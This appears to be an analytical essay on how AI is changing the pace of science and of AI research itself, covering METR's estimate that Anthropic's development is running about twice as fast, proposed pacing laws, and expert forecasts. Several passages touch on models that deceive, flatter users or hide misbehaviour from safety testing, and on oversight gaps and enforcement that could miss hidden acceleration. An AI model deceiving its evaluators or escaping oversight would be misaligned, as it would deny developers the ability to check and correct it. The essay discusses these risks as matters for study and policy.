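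Polished prose used to help readers choose among papers, but AI has made it a less reliable signal. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published after peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers who can no longer tell from the style how much care went into a paper have one more reason to rely on the author's reputation.

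The historical evidence doesn't prove that too many papers caused the slowdown. Discoveries may have become harder as the easy problems ran out, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this because new tools keep opening new fields. The measures of progress are also open to dispute. Nobel committees may take longer to recognise good work than they used to, and AlphaFold isn't disruptive according to one popular measure of how far a paper disrupts its field. The argument about attention also depends on people doing the reading, and would weaken if AI systems became good at finding the few papers that matter.

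#### Errors and retractions

Competition can also reward careless work if nobody finds the mistakes until after the job or grant is awarded. Kapoor and Narayanan report that, even before generative AI, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found none that had produced a clinically useful tool.

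Retractions are a similar problem, but not in every field. Castro-Torres and colleagues studied 227 million works and found that AI-based papers had higher retraction rates in all of the social sciences and humanities and in every health field except veterinary science. In dentistry, 0.92 of every 1,000 AI-based papers were retracted, compared with 0.44 for papers using other methods. The highest figure was in education, at 12.3 per 1,000. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI-based papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields. Many researchers in those fields develop AI methods, so they may be better at spotting misuse.

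Retraction rates are a mixed signal, because a field that finds more of its mistakes also retracts more papers. AI papers also attract more readers, who may notice more errors, although the gap in retraction rates between AI-based and other papers remained among papers cited at least once. Even in education, only slightly more than 1% of AI-based papers were retracted. These rates are a better guide to where AI has been misused than to how much of the research is wrong.

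#### Looking for acceleration

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for signs of faster research in about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. Among the large categories, only artificial intelligence stood out, with more than four times as many papers as a few years earlier. Papers overall didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems. Authors who had posted before 2020 appeared on more papers each year, but the increase mostly disappeared when Brand divided credit for each paper among its co-authors. Some of the higher output that Kusumegi and colleagues found could therefore come from people joining more teams.

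Brand also had AI models look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs. If mathematicians were using AI to check their work before posting it, the number of errors that AI can find should have fallen. If anything, it rose in 2025, and the errors included algebra slips that a language model could easily have caught. The models may have been wrong about some proofs, but that wouldn't hide a large improvement unless they judged recent papers more strictly. The tools were cheap and effective, and mathematicians compete hard for jobs, yet many apparently hadn't used them where they would have helped most.

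The analysis came out in June 2026, before that autumn's record submissions and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also covers only public papers, so it would miss gains inside companies. A count of papers or theorems can also give a very incomplete picture, since the Riemann proof would add just one to the total.

### Using AI to check old results

AI tools can produce careless papers, but they can also find the mistakes in them. Kapoor and Narayanan mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for errors in published research. In early 2026 Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had Claude Code replicate one of his earlier papers and published the result with the prompts. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* calls this a best case for AI in research, because replication is important, tedious and brings little prestige.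 A reader of the essay pointed out that Hall's instructions were longer than the paper.

Competition won't spread this use of AI while hiring committees give little credit for it, but committees could make errors hurt a candidate's chances. In the game, the committee could screen every paper with AI and ignore those with serious mistakes. If half of a lone adopter's papers failed and all her rival's passed, she would have only 1.5 times as many sound papers as she would without AI, and would gain nothing by adopting it. Using AI to fix the mistakes before she applied would raise her expected payoff from 50 to 65, the same gain of 15 that she got from writing three times as many papers when the committee didn't screen them.

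## Automation of AI research inside AI companies

Journals, grant panels and hiring committees cause much of the delay in other fields, but AI companies can use a better training method without going through any of them. If competition can remove delays in any field, it should do so in this one. Some slow steps remain, however, and the head of Anthropic now wants the law to add another slow step.

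### Frictions that are missing

AI tends to do best at tasks that it can carry out on a computer and test quickly, and AI research includes many of these. Researchers work on code, data and models, which an agent can handle without a robot. An engineer can time a program to see whether it runs faster, and a researcher can try a new training method on a small model overnight.

The staff also know the tools unusually well, and people who study AI were already among the heaviest users of Claude for research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. They note that people who build a model know which tasks to give it and naturally test and adapt new models on their own work. One participant from an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand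 training environments (simulated tasks for future models to practise on), more than he could ever have built himself.

Cost is also less of an obstacle for AI companies. Brand, who used coding agents to study arXiv papers, guessed that this work would cost over $1,000 a month at the usual price, and that developing new science would take at least ten times as much AI use. Many university departments would refuse to pay $10,000 a month for one researcher. An AI company pays only what it costs to run its own chips, although it can't use those chips for anything else at the same time.

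AI companies also face stronger competition than many university departments do. A company that leads its rivals by a few months can lose that lead within one generation of models.

### Steps that still take time

Computing power limits how many experiments an AI company can run, much as laboratory space does in other fields. A company with enough chips for 100 medium-sized experiments a month will still run only 100 if agents raise the number of proposed experiments from 100 to 1,000. The agents need chips too. If they use 20% of the supply, the company can run only 80 experiments and has to learn 25% more from each to learn as much as before. But this limit is less rigid than a biological one such as the lifespan of a mouse. Agents can pick better experiments, or find a way to train the same model with half the chips, which doubles the number of experiments the company can run.

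Someone also has to judge which experiments are worth running. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers, who write code, watch training runs and fix bugs, from research scientists, who choose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide who gets the chips. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering. A company that speeds up only its engineering can run experiments faster but still choose the wrong ones.

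Checking takes time because agents can produce more code and make more decisions in an hour than people can review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI could narrow the gap by helping with reviews, or widen it if staff stop writing code and lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

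Security rules also slow agents down. A company may let an agent edit test code freely but require a person's approval before it starts a large training run or accesses the files that contain a model. An agent that finishes its preparations at ten in the evening may then wait until nine the next morning for approval, which could easily be longer than the preparations took.

Outside rules have had less effect so far. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some governments had passed laws requiring AI developers to publish information, but those laws didn't focus on the automation of AI research. Companies also set thresholds for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it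 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A threshold does little to slow automation if the company that sets it also judges whether it has been crossed and can interpret the evidence in its own favour.

### How to measure automation

Forecasters often extend an easily measured trend, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes tracking the work of AI R&D directly. Epoch AI found the US Department of Labor's task database too vague for this purpose. The closest occupation lists 15 tasks, one of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

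Epoch AI's own list, published in June 2026, has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running experiments and models, for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips healthy and keeping the public service stable. The team split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It then rated each task on this scale:

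| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

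Epoch AI says that the ratings are subjective and that the list may have gaps. Averaging the ratings could also easily mislead. If nine of ten equally long tasks scored 5 and the tenth scored 1, the average would be 4.6, but by the bottleneck formula the whole project could go at most ten times faster. Some tasks on the list may never need automating, because AI systems working with one another may not need, for example, a memo that summarises results for colleagues. AI might also improve itself by methods that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

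Chan and colleagues propose fourteen indicators of how far AI research has been automated inside AI companies. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from daily operations and four from how the company is organised. The easiest to collect are scores on tests of AI research skills, but these tests leave out long, ambiguous projects, and the answers may leak into a model's training data. Comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks better shows who is still needed, but it costs much more, and the result depends on how skilled the people are.

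Another indicator is the share of research spending that goes on computing rather than staff, which should rise as AI replaces people. But it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on computing has a share of 70%. If it doubles its spending on computing to train a larger model, the share reaches 82% without any automation. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. More use of AI in important decisions would be alarming if defects in AI-written code were rising, and much less so if they were falling.

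Better data may still not settle how far automation will go. Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop talked past one another because they had different pictures of the process in mind:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way.
- In a fizzle, AI also does a growing share of the work, but each improvement yields too little to sustain the next, and abilities level off early.
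- Under Amdahl's law, AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The same observation can fit several of these forecasts. In 2025 AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software, which they expected to be fixed soon. When AI automates another task, optimists count it as a step towards automating the rest, and sceptics reply that it was one of the easy tasks. But data can refute a forecast that includes a number, as happened in November 2026.

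### Trials and surveys of programmers

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much AI helped them by about 40 percentage points on average.

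That trial is now out of date because coding agents have improved so much since. METR (2026) began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, and the interval again included zero.

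METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and finding people who will work without it gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them, the true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of those five, the trial measures a saving of 8%.

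Researchers have therefore turned to weaker methods. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same tasks without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The staff had chosen which tasks to give to the agent, so their work as a whole can't have sped up by as much.

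METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. Few of the people METR e-mailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

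Surveys inside AI companies have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated they were about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model as they would be without it. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this means Anthropic would be as well off if it lost its AI tools and every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

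### More code, few more releases

Companies can count code more easily than they can measure productivity. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into the shared codebase as in 2021–2024.

METR (2026) calculated what this would imply for researchers. In one standard economic model, output is proportional to

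code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR tried several models and got more than 2 from all of them. The calculation assumes, however, that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

Evidence from other programmers casts doubt on that assumption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

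| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review the changes and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes each a very poor substitute for the other. If both mattered equally at some stage, doubling AI's contribution would raise output there by 21%, and making it unlimited would raise output by only 26%.

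The extra software didn't attract more users either. New apps became more common from mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total app use in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

If research at Anthropic depended on code as weakly as releases do on GitHub, eight times as much code would multiply its output by about 1.2, not 2.8. The true figure is probably between the two. A company's experimental code needs no customers, and a researcher may run it once and throw it away, so some of the bottlenecks on GitHub don't apply. But people still have to review the code that trains the company's main models. The GitHub study also mostly leaves out companies' private software.

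### Anthropic's pace in 2026

A more direct approach is to ask whether the models are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

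METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that either the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

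According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with clear answers, which are also the problems AI learns fastest. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

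METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. That is well below the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two figures measure different things, because a shortage of chips can hold back progress even when researchers' output doubles.

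Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

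Public models alone would have given weaker evidence of a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that they could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk and took part in the CSET workshop, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lowest alternative estimate is below it.

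METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The finding also wouldn't persuade everyone at the CSET workshop. There may be no bottleneck, or the work may not yet be fast enough for one to matter.

### Doing research and choosing it

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that agents are already better at carrying out some AI research than at choosing what to research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

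The task suited AI well because each failure came with a score, so an agent could tell at once whether a change had helped, and because small models take little compute to retrain. Researchers have no agreed score for whether a much stronger model is safe, particularly if the model might hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may therefore speed up less than research on AI's abilities.

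*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement directly by asking models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move any score on the test by about ten points either way, so even the 60% may reflect little skill. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and coding in the meantime, but this evidently didn't make them better at judging research proposals.

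If the experts' labels are right, a company with enough chips to test one proposal from each pair would pick the better one 77% of the time with human judges and 60% with the model, so human judges would give it about 28% more good experiments from the same chips. But the labels are only opinions, and AI seems to do better when an experiment determines which idea is better. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which AI sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Companies may therefore automate the choice of small technical changes well before the choice of a research direction.

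### Does competition rule out delay?

Many people in the industry believe that companies can't hold back, because a company that doesn't let its best model build the next one will lose ground to a rival that does, and the rival may be less careful. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. The incentives are the same as in the adoption game between two job candidates, except that the prize is a stronger model.

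Others reply that AI's ability to improve itself doesn't make its adoption accelerate in the same way. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* quotes this argument from Citadel Securities, a trading firm. The firm argues that however fast AI improves, customers still have to reorganise their work around it and comply with new regulations, and the last to adopt it gain the least. Adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve even when the technology's improvement doesn't.

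The post accepts this but expresses doubt that slow firms will survive. If 10% of firms adopt AI and together come to supply half the market's output, statistics that count firms would make the change look small.

Citadel's argument is about the rest of the economy and applies much less inside an AI company, where the people who improve the technology also use it. They don't need a salesman or a new building, and they can rewrite their own procedures in a week. The argument still limits what rapid progress inside AI companies would mean elsewhere. That question is tied to the dispute over whether AI will automate its own research before most other work.

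AI companies can delay despite competition, but a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every serious rival removes most of that disadvantage, provided that someone can detect violations.

### Waiting on purpose

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees who want a slowdown can't easily bring one about themselves, because their employers can replace anyone who works more slowly.

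Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, host independent evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

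A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each new model, and AI makes the work three times as fast. The cycle falls to 60 days. With a 75-day wait it takes 135 days, so the company gains a factor of 1.33 instead of 3. In general, if AI makes the work k times as fast and the wait lasts W days, the gain is

180 / (180/k + W)

| Speed-up from AI | No wait | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
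|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 times | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 10.00 | 2.31 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

If AI doubles the speed of the work, a 90-day wait cancels the entire gain. With a 75-day wait, the company couldn't develop models more than 2.4 times as fast even if AI did all the work instantly. The wait is meant to be a bottleneck that better AI can't shorten. If outside evaluators need 45 days to test a model, a 60-day cycle leaves them 15 days to persuade anyone to act on a problem, while a 135-day cycle leaves them 90 days.

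These figures assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait. Amodei's proposal restricts only the new model's help, so staff could keep working with the old one. If the old model makes them twice as fast, they finish 150 of the 180 days' work during the 75-day wait. With the new model, they finish the remaining 30 days' work in 10 days, so the cycle takes 85 days, a 2.1-fold speedup. Such a wait would slow research much less than the simple calculation implies, unless the new model were far better than the old one.

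David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a term for established companies shaping the rules to protect themselves. The charge is plausible for assessments and resident evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the wait, which would hold back the fastest company most. A 75-day wait adds 125% to a 60-day cycle but only 42% to a 180-day one.

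Rivals outside the law's reach are a more serious problem. Suppose a rival starts 90 days behind with equally good tools and no wait. The leader finishes its second model on day 270, and the rival finishes its second on day 210. If the leader can keep working during the wait and needs only 85 days for each model, the rival doesn't overtake it until the fourth model. The rival would also need as many chips as the leader, so a short wait might be tolerable for a country whose companies have far more computing power than their rivals.

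Regulators would also have to define a "much stronger" model. METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and lawyers could argue over a legal threshold in the same way. If a ten-point gain on an index triggered the wait, a company could make two six-point gains without ever waiting. A rule based on the total gain since the last wait would prevent this, but lawyers could still dispute the choice of index.

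Waiting to use a new model could also delay useful work, because the model that would speed up development of the next generation might find safety problems in the current one. An exemption for safety research may be hard to apply, because the same agent can often do both safety and capabilities research, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

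Enforcement may be the hardest part, because satellites can show a large data centre under construction but not which model wrote the code running inside it. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems come into use. METR's stay at Anthropic suggests outside evaluators could observe such work if they had access to internal data. But Anthropic invited METR and decided what it could publish, and an inspector checking whether a company had kept to a wait would need the right to enter without an invitation.

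## Published forecasts and how to combine their parts

Forecasts soon go out of date when models improve this fast. In 2025 most experts doubted that AI would help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2030, but it did about fourteen months later. The same experts' forecasts for medicine are still untested. Most published forecasts cover only one part of the question, such as how many papers will involve AI or what AI will be able to do, so predicting how much automation will differ between fields requires combining several of them.

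### How many papers will involve AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the 339 experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for numerical forecasts every month. The experts come from universities, industry and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Narayanan, the best-known defender of the slow view, co-wrote the paper.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts about science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The respondents were 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. One question was what percentage of 2030 publications in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in a repeat of Duede and colleagues'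 study of abstracts. The table gives the answers to this and two other questions.

| What experts forecast | Median | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-engaged share of papers in the three fields, 2030 | about 30% | 15–50% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | about 10–50% |

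A tenth of the experts expected fewer than 10% of papers to be AI-engaged, and another tenth expected more than 70%. The public's median was 21%. The actual share was 3% in 2022, so the experts' median implies growth of about 33% a year, compared with about 7% a year between 1985 and 2022.

Recent growth looks slower than that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 63,547 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, a rise of 26%. At that rate, a share of 3% in 2022 would reach 19% in 2030, or less if the total number of papers also grew. But the two counts may define AI papers differently, and one year of growth is a weak basis for a projection.

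LEAP reports the same rounded figure for all three fields, which probably hides a large difference between them. A steady climb from 3% to 30% would pass through about 5% in 2024. For that year, Castro-Torres and colleagues found about twice that share in the physical sciences and engineering, but a lower share in the health sciences. The panel also had no group of physicists, materials scientists or doctors, who might have separated the fields more.

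Many experts gave a low forecast because they thought AI would become as ordinary as a computer and authors would stop mentioning it in abstracts. Someone who answered 15% for this reason may expect more adoption than someone who answered 50%. Others expected obstacles, including older researchers' reluctance, a conservative publishing culture in theoretical physics, and privacy and regulation in medicine. Some forecasters also saw little use for AI in the trials and observed cases that many medical papers report.

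### What researchers and AI company staff expect

新智元 reports that in Anthropic's survey of 528 researchers, 38% thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to by 2030. Only 40% expected AI to be able to complete a whole project independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035. The other 36% expected this after 2035 or never. If the share rises steadily between 2030 and 2035, half the respondents expect it by about 2032.

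The respondents were mostly active AI users, so they may have been more hopeful than their colleagues. They may also have had different ideas of what a whole project involves. For a computational biologist, it could mean reanalysing a public dataset, which an agent can already attempt. For someone who works with mice, it would require a robot, or a person willing to take instructions from an agent. Even if AI can complete a project alone, it will do so only if researchers let it.

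Other surveys found more agreement because they asked about weaker claims. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that 69.2% of researchers expected AI to transform or even revolutionise their field within ten years. In OpenAI's survey, almost all respondents expected AI to bring forward a discovery that would otherwise take ten years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a forecast, not evidence of faster research. The survey result also counts scientists who expected to save a month the same as those who expected to save nine years.

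In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on those models.

LEAP's experts are closer to the public on this than to the staff, although the questions differ. Murphy and colleagues asked them which of three scenarios the panel would judge in 2030 to be closest to what had happened. On average they gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, in which AI stays near its 2025 abilities. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objects that these figures aren't probabilities. The question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario, so an expert who was 99% sure that 30% would choose slow progress should answer 30%, and so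 should one who was only 51% sure. We therefore can't infer much from the figures about how likely the panel thought slow progress was.

### Mathematics as a test

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of them by 2027. In June 2025 the institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026.

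One surprise doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The experts' reasons are a better test. Many who gave low forecasts argued that language models could recombine known techniques but lacked the creativity for such a problem, and some thought entirely new designs would be needed. Most who gave high forecasts expected steady improvements to language models to be enough, especially alongside tools such as Lean and human collaborators, and this was close to what happened.

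Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which extended trends in investment, computing power and test scores, was also too cautious about mathematics. It predicted that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, a milestone AI passed about four years early. It also predicted that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. All of this is desk research, and the report warned that these abilities might not have their full effect until after 2030.

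Some LEAP forecasters who gave low estimates had a different objection, which is still valid. The prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, so nobody can win the prize for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028, although mathematicians accepted the proof in a day. A forecast of the award, unlike a forecast of the discovery, would have had to allow for this wait.

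Forecasts from 2025 were not all too slow by the same amount. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to supply 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030. Forecasters who gave low figures pointed out that approval usually takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun a phase III trial, the large final test. Even an excellent drug designed by AI in 2027 would not reach patients until 2035 if testing and approval took eight years. Better models than expected therefore hardly change the forecast for 2030 but could greatly change the one for 2040.

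The experts disagreed about whether AI also picks drugs that are more likely to work. Optimists cited high success rates in phase I, where researchers mainly test safety. Sceptics replied that early AI drugs got through phase I quickly but did no better than usual in phase II. Superforecasters were usually at least as cautious as the experts, but they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of these sales in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

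### Which work AI automates first

A forecast for any one field also depends on what AI automates before it. Some people expect AI to automate AI R&D first, some expect it to automate mathematics first, and others expect it to spread across the whole economy at roughly the same time.

The case for AI R&D rests on feedback. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, consider what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They use r for the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest version, better software supplies proportionally more research effort, and each doubling takes

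2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9.5 months and the one after that 7.6. If r is 0.7, they take 16 and 22 months, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson think r could well be above 1, but they recognise that experiments need chips and that a shortage could hold the process back.

Proofs take so few resources to check that AI can practise mathematics more easily than AI research, where testing an idea may mean training a model. AI's most striking research results so far have also been in mathematics. But skill at proofs may not carry over to other research. Recent models became much better at mathematics while remaining poor at judging proposals for AI safety research.

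Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people overrate research as a source of AI's economic value. Ordinary jobs account for far more of the economy than research does, and they think R&D has contributed less to growth than people tend to assume. They also argue that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, including long projects, practical work and coordination with other people. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect broad automation to arrive before AI has taken over research.

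The obvious reply is that AI need not do the most valuable work first. AI companies can use a model on their own code before selling the model to anyone, while a hospital or a builder has to change much more to use it. Erdil and Barnett's point about practical work is also stronger for biology than for AI R&D, which needs chips but very little laboratory work.

Evidence from 2026 favours this reply, though not decisively. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought the same of theirs. If both groups are right about their own work, AI will be able to do far more of the work at AI companies than in the wider economy. LEAP's median expert expected generative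 AI merely to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

The order of automation affects the gap between fields. If mathematics comes first and the skill doesn't carry over, mathematics moves ahead of all other fields, including other desk-based ones. If AI R&D comes first, better models reach every discipline, and the fields that do little physical work gain most. Broad automation would narrow the gap most, because AI would learn to handle equipment and run organisations while it learned to do research.

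### Combining adoption and ability

A simple formula combines two of the parts. Suppose a share a of a field's researchers adopt AI and each produces g times as much as before, while everyone else produces the same as before. The field's output, compared with its old level, is (1 − a) + a × g, or

output = 1 + a(g − 1)

The example below uses illustrative inputs, not forecasts. The gains are close to those in Anthropic's scenario in which AI does all non-physical work.

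| Field | Gain per adopter (g) | Share adopting (a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk-based field | 15 | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| Laboratory field, slow to adopt | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Laboratory field after catching up | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.25 |

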